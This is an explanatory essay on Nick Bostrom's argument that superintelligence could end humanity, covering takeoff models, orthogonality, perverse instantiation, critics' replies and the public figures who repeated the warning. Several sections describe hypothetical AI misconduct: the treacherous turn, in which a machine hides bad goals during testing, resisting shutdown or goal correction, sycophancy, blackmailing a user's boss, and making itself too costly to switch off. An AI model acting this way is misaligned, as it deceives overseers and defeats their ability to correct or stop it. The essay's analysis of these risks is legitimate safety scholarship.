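# Is superintelligence the most dangerous invention in history? Bostrom's argument and the reply that AI has no hostility

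## What is superintelligence, and what would make an invention the most dangerous in history?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded and led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, has argued since the early 2000s that such a machine could end human history. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and several famous scientists and businessmen have repeated his warning. Others, including prominent AI researchers, reject it, and some of them object that it assumes machines would have malice, which they say only evolved creatures have.

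### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as a mind that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted wisdom and social skills among them as well as scientific creativity. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, described it as an intellect that far surpasses human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest".

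Both versions require breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess, and Bostrom thought it was not vastly better than the best players even at that. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either. They do things that no single person could do, but in Bostrom's view their parts are not integrated enough to form one intellect, and in many fields they do much worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community. In 2014 he was somewhat more willing to count groups. He listed collective superintelligence, in which many lesser minds split a problem between them, alongside minds that are much faster than human ones and minds that are better in quality.

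Bostrom left open what a superintelligence would be made of and whether it would be conscious, so a machine that felt nothing could meet his definition.

Wilks (2019), a critic of the book, noted that Bostrom admits his preliminary definition is vague, and complained that Bostrom declares AI dangerous without examining its methods, goals and successes in detail. The definition is indeed vague, since "virtually all domains" sets no exact threshold, and a machine could outdo every living mathematician while still doing badly at something a child finds easy. But the argument about danger depends less on the exact threshold than on whether a machine could outplan the people who might want to stop it.

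### Agents, goals and training

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some result. For example, a program told to arrange a cheap weekend in Lisbon is an agent if it compares fares, picks a hotel and pays, but not if it only prints a list of fares. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI agent" for a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, with uncertain outcomes along the way and little or no human oversight.

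An objective is the quantity or goal that people build or train an AI system to achieve. For the route planner in a car it might be the shortest travel time. Theorists often write an agent's preferences as a "utility function", which gives every possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The ideal agent that Bostrom describes in his first chapter works out, for each action *a* open to it, how probable each possible world *w* would be if it took that action, multiplies each probability by the utility of that world, and adds up the results:

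$$EU(a) = \sum_w P(w \mid a)\,U(w)$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent, a soaking scores −10, carrying an umbrella scores −2 in any weather, and a dry walk without one scores 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−10) = −3. Taking it has an expected utility of −2, so the agent takes it. No physical computer could run this calculation over all possible worlds, since even a single screen of a million pixels, each on or off, has more possible states than all the computations the universe will ever perform could count. The formula is still useful as an ideal. It includes the agent's beliefs and preferences, but has no separate term for affection or spite.

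An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. If a man saves up for a train ticket to visit his daughter, the visit is his final goal, and the money and the ticket are instrumental goals.

Modern AI systems get their abilities from training. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (Scientific American, 2015), the neuroscientist Christof Koch describes how software learns to identify faces. The software receives an image, and the training procedure slightly adjusts numbers inside the program depending on whether it identified the face correctly. This happens again and again. A spam filter can learn the same way from messages that people have marked as junk. Engineers choose the objective and the examples, but they do not write the resulting rules by hand and may not know what they are.

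That gap is why researchers work on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people want. Misalignment is the failure to do so. A video app trained to maximise viewing time is misaligned if it meets that objective by keeping a schoolboy awake until three in the morning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls a badly chosen objective "goal misspecification" and distinguishes it from "goal misgeneralization", in which the objective is right but the system learns a different goal that produces the right behaviour in training. A dog that has learned to sit on command only in the kitchen has misgeneralised in roughly this sense.

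The last term is existential risk. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car and a fatal crash are both personal losses, but only the crash is terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone, but people can endure it. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Under the second half of that definition, a disaster could be existential even if billions of people survived.

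### Good's last invention

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, expressed most of this worry before Bostrom did. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted that a capable enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He expected the result to be either utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

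Good's better-known passage dates from 1965, and Bostrom reprints it. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones, and the "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

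On organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* page, the sentence ends at "make", which leaves out the condition and makes it read as a promise of leisure. Good did want the machine, and according to the same page he held that human survival depended on building one early. But his promise depended on the machine being docile, and he did not show how anyone would make sure it was. Bostrom calls this unsolved part the control problem.

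### Three measures of danger

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so it has caused no deaths, and any claim about its danger has to be a forecast. Such a forecast has three parts that people often conflate: how likely a disaster is, how far it would reach, and whether anyone could undo it. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are the other obvious candidates for the most dangerous invention in history.

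The evidence on probability is firmest for nuclear weapons, because the arsenals exist and there have been near misses. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, retells one from the Cuban missile crisis, when a Soviet submarine captain ordered a nuclear strike and an officer named Vasili Arkhipov talked him out of it. For pathogens, the evidence includes laboratory accidents. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. Superintelligence has no such record. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom, the man most associated with the warning about superintelligence, listed ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability as he saw it. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first,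 nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion.

Nuclear war, pathogens and superintelligence differ more in how widely they could cause harm. An all-out nuclear war might bring down civilisation, and Bostrom stressed that its effects on the climate are poorly understood, but he did not count a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, as an existential risk. A pathogen would need an unusual combination of long latency, high virulence and high mortality to reach everyone. In Bostrom's example of superintelligence, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The example is fanciful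 and assumes that the machine has enormous power, but a machine with that much power could kill everyone.

Nuclear weapons, new viruses and superintelligence differ most in whether people could recover. Survivors of a nuclear war could in principle rebuild, and warheads do not resist being dismantled. Medicine can produce vaccines against a new virus, though Bostrom saw no guarantee that defence would keep pace with attack. A superintelligence with the wrong goals, unlike a bomb or a virus, would plan to keep itself in existence by outwitting its makers. Once it exists, Bostrom wrote, "it would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences", so people would probably get only one chance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Knowledge is hard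 to take back in all three cases. "We're not very good at uninventing things," Bostrom said in an interview with Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*.

Bostrom's case for ranking superintelligence as the most dangerous invention therefore rests mainly on extent and irreversibility, and does not depend on a high probability of catastrophe. An event with a 1 per cent chance of killing all of the world's roughly eight billion people has an expected death toll of 80 million, compared with 50 million for an event with a 50 per cent chance of killing 100 million. The larger figure excludes the generations who would never be born. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, includes them and concludes that on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk are enormously valuable. Greaves, in *Concepts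 of existential catastrophe*, describes the same reasoning for nuclear weapons and synthetic biology as well as advanced AI.

This kind of arithmetic can prove too much, because large enough stakes can justify attention to any story with a probability above zero. Bostrom himself once wrote a dialogue in which a mugger uses this reasoning on Pascal. His claim about AI is more restrained. He wrote that the intelligence explosion would deserve "the utmost seriousness" even if people knew it to have only a "moderately small probability", which is still well above a bare possibility. The overall risk combines the chance that someone builds a superintelligence with the chance of disaster if someone does, and critics attack the two separately. If the first chance is one in two and the second is one in ten, the overall risk is one in twenty.

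Bostrom did not think the second probability was small either. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a reconstruction of his reasoning, gives his thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, found only "weak plausibility" for scenarios in which people lose control of such systems, but still treated this as a reason for continued monitoring. A reader could accept that finding and still rank superintelligence first for extent and irreversibility, but could not also hold that the probability is practically nil.

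### What Bostrom wrote and what others wrote for him

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would be "the most important invention ever made". He called it important for its benefits as much as its risks, and his list of what such a machine might develop includes ways to eliminate ageing and disease as well as advanced weaponry. In his 2014 preface he called the prospect "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced", and probably its last, whether people succeed or fail.

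The stronger comparisons come from journalists. Khatchadourian summarised the book as arguing that true AI might pose a greater danger than every earlier threat from technology, including nuclear weapons. Miles reported Bostrom's view to be that "the biggest danger of all may be superintelligence". Both summaries are reasonable and keep the uncertainty. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* went further by omitting "quite possibly" from the line about the most daunting challenge and reporting Bostrom's conclusion as being that "malevolent or indifferent" AI will likely destroy us all if we fail to meet the challenge. The phrase "most dangerous invention in history" is best taken as shorthand for his position, not as a quotation.

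The main dispute is whether a superintelligence would have to be malevolent to be dangerous. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence could destroy humanity or permanently take control from it. Critics such as Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, answer that machines did not evolve and so have no hatred or wish to dominate. Bostrom had already granted much of this in his 2014 book, where he wrote that one should not expect love, hate or pride to move a typical AI, because engineers would have to make a deliberate and expensive effort to put such feelings in. His defenders reply that a system can be dangerous without hostility, since it can destroy what stands in its way while pursuing an ordinary goal. Some people on both sides would use other AI systems to monitor and restrain the dangerous ones, which helps only if the monitoring systems are docile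 in Good's sense.

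## How does Bostrom argue that superintelligence could end humanity?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* runs to about 350 pages and hedges most of its claims, so readers have had to extract the argument for themselves, and they disagree about how many premises it has. Ceglowski (2016), in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a sceptical talk at a web conference, counted six. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, listed eight propositions, and Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, needed only two. In roughly the order of the book, the argument goes like this:

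1. Machines can come to exceed human intelligence in practically every field.
2. The passage from roughly human level to far beyond it may be fast.
3. The first system to make that passage may gain a lead that nobody can contest, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The system's final goal need not be one that people share.
5. People find it hard to specify a goal that they would be glad to see a very powerful machine achieve.
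6. A misaligned system may behave well until it is too strong for anyone to stop.
7. People may therefore get only one chance to give it the right goal.

Bostrom's argument that a wrong goal could lead to everyone's death also depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals favour the same instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Without this claim, which has its own critics, a machine with a silly goal might be useless rather than dangerous.

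The claims about goals do not depend on the claims about power. A machine could have a bizarre goal whether it took a week or fifty years to surpass its makers, and a machine with excellent goals could still take over the world quickly. However, the size of a leading project's advantage depends heavily on how fast capabilities grow. If they double every month, a project three months ahead of its nearest rival is eight times as capable. If they double every year, it is only about 1.2 times as capable.

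Bostrom's conclusion could still hold if some of his premises were false. If the transition to superintelligence is slow, people get more time and probably more warnings, but misaligned systems that spread through the economy over thirty years could still end up in control of it. If misaligned systems misbehave openly while they are weak, people can see the problem, though they may not fix it. The conclusion could not hold if machines never passed human level, or if great intelligence always brought good values with it. It would also be much weaker if good goals were easy to specify, since the main remaining danger would be people choosing bad ones.

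Suppose each of the first six claims has an 80 per cent probability and the claims are independent. The chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. If disaster requires neither speed nor concealment, only four of the claims are needed, and the chance rises to about 41 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and the claims are not really independent, but the two results differ only because they count different premises as necessary.

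### Can machines pass human level?

Ceglowski set out the case that superintelligence is possible more clearly than many believers do. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible. The brain is an ordinary, though very complicated, arrangement of matter. No physical law caps intelligence at the human level. He compared intelligence to speed. Before industry, a person who met a cheetah might have thought that nothing could go faster. Evolution had no direct route to a motorcycle, but people built one.

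Bostrom adds that digital minds would have large advantages over brains. In a mostly favourable review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) mentions that people can copy and edit software and easily expand its memory and processing power. Bostrom also borrows a comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and says that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the one between Einstein and a superintelligence.

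This talk of levels assumes that a mind can have more or less intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* calls Bostrom's thin account of intelligence the biggest problem with his argument. The complaint is reasonable, but it may not matter much to the conclusion. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a critical review by a developer of general-purpose AI, credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the reply that the argument can work even if "intelligence" is a mix of different abilities, as long as technology can keep raising some of the important ones. Benthall argues that the only abilities that matter for an intelligence explosion are those that help to improve intelligence, so a machine that is bad at poetry could still set one off.

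### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom distinguishes three speeds at which AI could go from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2003 he wrote that the last stage might be "a matter of days rather than years". His later book is a little more cautious. In the relevant chapter, as summarised in *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), he considers a fast or moderate takeoff likely but says that nobody can rule out a slow one.

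His reasoning rests on a formula:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence and *dI/dt* is how quickly it rises. *O* is optimisation power, the effort put into making the system more intelligent, and *R* is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Learning Greek is roughly similar. A student who doubles her hours learns twice as fast, unless the material also becomes twice as hard, in which case her pace stays the same.

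Bostrom gives no units for the formula's three quantities, and Grace treats the formula as true by definition. It can't be used to predict anything without assumptions about how effort and difficulty will change.

At first, people do the work of improving the system. Bostrom expects them to put in more effort once a machine reaches human level, because success attracts money and researchers. After a point he calls the crossover, the system improves mainly through its own work. Grace shows how far an ordinary useful product is from that point. Suppose Google makes online searches 10 per cent faster. If its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their total working time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

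After the crossover, suppose the system supplies all the effort in proportion to its intelligence, so that *O = αI*. Everything then depends on recalcitrance. If it stays constant at *k*, the formula becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{k}\,I, \qquad I(t) = I_0\,e^{\alpha t/k}$$

This is exponential growth, like compound interest. If *α/k* equals 1 per year, the system's level doubles about every eight months for as long as the conditions last. Benthall adds a fixed contribution from human researchers and still gets exponential growth.

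Now suppose that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that *R = k/I*. Each gain adds effort and also makes the next gain easier:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{k}\,I^2, \qquad I(t) = \frac{I_0}{1 - \alpha I_0 t/k}$$

The denominator reaches zero at a definite time, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. With the same numbers, this happens exactly one year after the start. The system reaches level 2 after six months, level 10 after nearly eleven, and level 100 with less than four days left.

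If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence (*R = kI*), the extra effort and difficulty cancel out, and the system gains the same amount every year. If recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence (*R = kI²*), each gain of the same size takes longer than the one before.

| Recalcitrance | Level after *t* years | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
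| Constant (*k*) | $e^t$ | 1.65 | 2.72 | about 22,000 |
| Falling (*k/I*) | $1/(1-t)$ | 2 | no finite value | none |
| Rising (*kI*) | $1+t$ | 1.5 | 2 | 11 |
| Rising steeply (*kI²*) | $\sqrt{1+2t}$ | 1.41 | 1.73 | 4.58 |

For the first six months, these systems behave so similarly that an observer could easily mistake one for another.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that falling recalcitrance does not always make intelligence infinite in a finite time. If recalcitrance falls only as the logarithm of intelligence rises, intelligence grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date. A system that started at level 2 could reach about 7 after a year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, so the distinction might not matter to people living through it.

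Ord's other point, which matters more in practice, is that a true runaway needs the generation time, the time it takes one system to help produce its successor, to shrink towards zero. An old essay by Yudkowsky, parts of which he has since repudiated, describes such a runaway. The speed of AI researchers doubles after two years, again after one year, then after six months, then three, and the infinite series fits into four years. But if building and training a successor always takes at least a month, the intervals can't keep halving. Growth may still be tremendous, but it never becomes infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects literally infinite growth. They expect growth to follow such a curve for a while and then slow as it meets some limit.

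He also sets out a model that economists have adapted to AI research, in which *A* measures how efficiently AI uses its computers. More efficient AI means more artificial researchers on the same machines. If the supply of computers stays fixed, efficiency grows in proportion to

$$A^{\,1+\lambda-\beta}$$

*λ* measures how much extra researchers help, given that they duplicate each other's work, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.4, the exponent is 1.3 and the model predicts runaway growth. If *λ* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.7, the exponent is 0.7 and growth is slower than exponential. Whether the model predicts a runaway therefore depends on two numbers that people have to estimate from the history of research. Ord notes that the model also describes an explosion of cheap labour and leaves out any gain in how clever each worker is.

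### Doubts about a fast takeoff

Benthall argues that recalcitrance will rise. He treats prediction as a central part of intelligence and asks how a machine could get better at it. It could compute more accurately, but only until its calculations were perfect. It could compute faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could not intelligently choose better starting assumptions, because any reason to change them would have to come from data. The remaining options are more data and more hardware, and a machine has to get both from the outside world. He concludes that a machine cannot cause an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own code.

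This is a good argument against the idea that a program could become godlike overnight on a single computer. It is weaker when a company can buy chips and collect data, and we can't tell from a limit at perfection how far below it present systems are. Benthall also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention that recalcitrance could rise, but in Grace's summary Bostrom does expect diminishing returns from better diets, drugs, genetic selection and eventually computer copies of human brains. Grace's own version of his argument still requires that recalcitrance not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence, and she thinks his case for a rapid takeoff fails.

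Grace's main objection is that more attention and money for AI falls far short of one project contributing more to its own progress than the rest of the world does. She also looked at renewable energy, where public funding jumped after the 1979 oil crisis, and found surprisingly little connection between funding and the rate of technical progress.

One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance now looks weak. He suggested that a machine of human-level intelligence could quickly read the whole internet and so become much better. A participant in Grace's online reading group asked why it would not have done that reading before it reached human level. Language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, learned from billions of documents while they were still poor at reasoning, so there is no longer reason to expect that particular leap.

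The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, thinks "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate tools. If so, "there's no one place to improve it", and no single project is likely to get far ahead of everyone else. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural networks, suggested in 2015 that AI might hit a wall of complexity that human intelligence may also face. He said this might explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. He has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about catastrophic risks from AI.

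LeCun made a similar objection in Seoul in October 2026. He said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. Park (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*, an article in Korean, that he added that present AI mostly replays knowledge people have built up, except in mathematics and software development. That exception damages his argument, because mathematics and software are a large part of AI research and, by Benthall's reasoning, are the abilities an intelligence explosion would need. Progress can also be gradual, with no sudden jumps, and still be very fast, as exponential growth is.

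### Does AI already speed up AI research?

Evidence that AI speeds up AI research would be directly relevant to Bostrom's formula, but some of it is weak. In May 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed what Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had written about AI research in its February risk report. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and question framing. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the important possibility that AI could speed up the work substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

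Ord lists several cases in which AI has helped to build AI. It has found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped to write the code for new systems and run experiments to improve them. He calls these minor examples of partial automation, and adds that leading AI companies increasingly talk of having a system do more of the work of building its successor.

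So AI does contribute to its own improvement, as Good and Bostrom expected. This does not settle whether the improvement will run away, because the work left to people limits the overall pace. If AI did a quarter of a laboratory's research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would take 75 per cent as long, or go about 1.33 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly, or also help people with the part they still led.

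One doubling of the pace also wouldn't show whether growth is faster than exponential. Models that kept doubling their rate of proportional improvement would grow faster than exponentially, but a single boost from a good new tool would look the same over a year or so, and only further measurements could tell the two apart. Recalcitrance remains unknown too. If the effort behind the models rose tenfold while the pace of progress doubled, by Bostrom's formula recalcitrance rose fivefold.

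None of this is very reassuring, since exponential growth and runaway growth both look modest at first. The evidence strongly suggests that AI can contribute to its own improvement, but it only slightly supports a takeoff within days.

### A lead that nobody can contest

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a technological lead sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". A superintelligence might gain it through what he calls cognitive superpowers, which include strategy, hacking, social manipulation and technological research. Copying the system would multiply these powers, and Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that once someone has built an artificial mind, another copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware to run it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom suggest in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that people might then be no more able to negotiate with a superintelligence than chimpanzees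 are with people.

In a 2019 online debate with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others, LeCun answered that physics limits the power of even the most intelligent machine, and that its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. He added that the attacker need not be very intelligent, since a virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one. Ceglowski made much the same point using the example of Stephen Hawking's cat. Hawking was one of the cleverest people alive, but his intelligence would not have put an unwilling cat into its carrier.

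Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat, though. Similarly, a machine that can earn money and persuade people could get them to do physical tasks for it. It might also arrange matters so that nobody wants to attack it. Another participant in Grace's reading group imagined a stock-trading AI that invests so that switching it off would ruin many powerful financial firms. The firms would defend the AI without it having to threaten them, and it would not need to be superintelligent.

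LeCun's point still applies in the early stages. AI systems depend on power stations and chip factories that people run, so a machine that killed everyone before it could run them itself would soon stop working. A machine with foresight would therefore have a reason to wait, which is itself a problem.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's explanation of why such a machine might do something terrible with its advantage begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with "more or less any final goal". "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, and a mind's position on the intelligence axis does not determine its position on the goal axis. Brundage gives the example of a person as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count blades of grass in a yard for the rest of his life. Such a person would be very odd, but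 the combination is not contradictory.

The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists any attempt to change that goal. It would turn whatever matter it could get, including people, into paperclips or paperclip factories. According to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Bostrom meant to expose our habit of picturing such a machine as a particularly clever maths nerd. He did not offer the example as a forecast. Bostrom's paper also allows for a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to free itself.

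The thesis therefore shows only that good values are not guaranteed. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who worry about AI of defending the modest claim that a clever machine could have bad goals, then proceeding as if they had shown that it probably would. Goertzel makes the same complaint. He notes that thermodynamics in principle allows your head to reassemble itself as a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, yet nobody worries about this. He argues that a mind picked at random from all possible minds might well care nothing for people, but that engineers build and teach minds rather than picking them at random.

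This is a fair criticism of anyone who rests the whole case on orthogonality. Goertzel also notes that Bostrom titles a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" when the chapter's answer is closer to "maybe". Any claim that bad goals are likely has to be based on how engineers give machines their goals.

Müller and Cannon also object to the thesis itself, arguing that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine needs general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. But the claim that any intelligence can be combined with any goal holds only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal the machine already has. The argument is invalid if the word changes meaning between premises, and they say that keeping a single meaning makes at least one premise false.

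A defender of Bostrom's argument can accept the distinction and still deny that it removes the danger. A machine might be able to examine its goals and see no reason to change them, just as a con man can understand honesty without being honest. Müller and Cannon would have to show that thinking about a goal tends to improve it, which some philosophers believe about people but nobody has demonstrated for machines. They do accept that badly designed instrumental AI could cause very significant damage.

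The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) objects in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no real intelligence can keep knowledge and values apart, because its values determine what it pays attention to. A chess game has about 30 possible moves at each turn and lasts about 60 turns, so there are about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, more than there are particles in the universe. A 500-word answer chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Heylighen says language models avoid the endless calculation that defeats Bostrom's ideal agent by going straight to the continuations that people would find plausible. In learning what is plausible, he argues, they absorb human values along with human knowledge. For example, a model that has to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly write something like "wrong".

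Heylighen is right about the ideal agent, but a machine can pursue a narrow aim extremely well with shortcuts, as Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov without examining 10⁸⁸ games. His point about language models is stronger, because they do learn a great deal about what people value. But he goes too far when he treats the texts they learn from as mostly benign. Those texts also include crime novels and histories of coups, and a model that can continue a sermon can also continue a ransom note. Heylighen himself imagines an AI that tries to save its user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss. He expects guardrails to prevent such obvious cases, but admits that people can sometimes get round them.

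### The electrodes

Because goals are hard to specify, a bad goal may be likely rather than just possible. Bostrom's main example is a machine with the final goal "make the project's sponsor happy". While the machine is weak, it can please the sponsor only in ordinary ways, by answering questions helpfully, having a delightful personality and making money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. It may know that he would hate the idea, but its goal is his happiness as the programmers defined it, and that definition does not include his opinion of the method.

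Bostrom calls such an outcome a perverse instantiation and gives several more examples. If the goal is to make us smile, the machine paralyses our faces into permanent smiles. If the programmers rule out interference with the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Each fix leaves other loopholes. His colleague Stuart Armstrong suggested that a machine told to keep people safe and happy might entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

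Goertzel thinks these stories count against only one way of building AI, in which programmers specify a quantity for the machine to maximise. A system that learns values by living among people might learn the wrong ones, but it would not follow the wording of its orders in ways that defeat their purpose. Current language models partly support his view. When asked how to make a friend happy, they are far more likely to suggest a birthday dinner than brain surgery, which makes Bostrom's 2014 examples look dated.

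However, training still uses a measure that can differ from what people want. Developers adjust language models according to which answers people prefer. Heylighen observes that this selects for sycophancy, and that chatbots have encouraged some users in delusions and even suicide. This is uncomfortably close to Bostrom's example of the sponsor, because the training rewarded approval as a stand-in for help, even when it was bad for the user. These systems could state the difference between flattery and help, so a machine's grasp of human values does not by itself determine what it will do.

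### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that testing, the usual way to find such faults, could fail because of what he calls the treacherous turn. He explains it through a story, in a passage that also circulates separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In the story, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but accidents decline as engineers make the systems smarter. Everyone learns that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is", which is true of those systems. Researchers then build a much more general machine and test it in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot affect the outside world. It behaves well, and even better as they improve it, so they let it out.

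Bostrom argues that a machine with a bad goal has reason to cooperate while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off or alter it. Once it is strong enough to stop them, it no longer has that reason. Good behaviour in the sandbox therefore doesn't show that a machine is safe, since a dangerous machine that understands its position would behave well there too.

Bostrom warns that this danger is not limited to machines that scheme to survive. A machine might not mind being shut down if it expected its makers to give the next system a similar goal. It might even deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would draw a false lesson and trust its successor more. The sponsor's machine could also turn dangerous without having planned to, after years of sincerely pleasing him, when it thought of the electrodes.

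Tests can reveal a machine's deception only if it sometimes fails them. Suppose engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that their machine is misaligned. If a misaligned machine would pass every test, the chance is still 10 per cent after a hundred passes. If it would instead have a 5 per cent chance of failing each test, independently of the others, its chance of passing all hundred is about 0.6 per cent, and the engineers can lower their estimate to less than one in a thousand. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on near-perfect concealment, at least in the tests that people think of running.

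Goertzel sees no particular reason to expect a treacherous turn. He proposed that researchers study machines of less than human intelligence to find out when such turns occur and whether a machine's relationship with its makers affects them. The suggestion is sensible, and researchers have since run such experiments. Bostrom would answer that people can't learn how well a strong machine would deceive them by watching a weak one do it badly. That is true, but they would at least learn that the weak machine's training had gone wrong.

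If concealment works, people have to get the goal right before the machine is strong. Bostrom considers two broad ways to control a superintelligence, limiting what it can do and shaping what it pursues. As *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument* reconstructs his view, limits are unreliable because the machine will probably see ways of acting on the world that its keepers have not imagined. Safety then depends almost entirely on its goals, and a machine with a decisive strategic advantage would not let anyone correct them. Bostrom writes of a fast takeoff, "Nobody even notices anything unusual before the game is already lost." Goertzel objects that this assumes a bad outcome, since a machine that rose just as quickly might turn out to be benevolent. But Bostrom's point about preparation holds in either case, because people who had no time to act could not influence which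 kind of machine they got.

In a slower transition to superintelligence, each generation of machines would be a little stronger than the last, and mistakes would show up while people could still correct them. Ord worries that self-improvement would take this away, because larger jumps between models leave society less opportunity to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

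## Which public figures repeated the warning, and what does their support show?

Between May 2014 and March 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly warned that very intelligent machines might endanger humanity. They sometimes gave their own arguments and sometimes just recommended Bostrom's book. Since 2023 the best-known warnings have come from people who build AI systems or study their safety.

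### From Hawking to Gates

Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek signed the earliest of these warnings, an op-ed published in The Independent in May 2014, about two months before *Superintelligence*. They began with the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, and wrote that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". They repeated Good's argument about self-improving machines and added that no physical law rules such machines out. Such a machine, they wrote, might outsmart financial markets and manipulate political leaders, and its long-term effects would depend on "whether it can be controlled at all".

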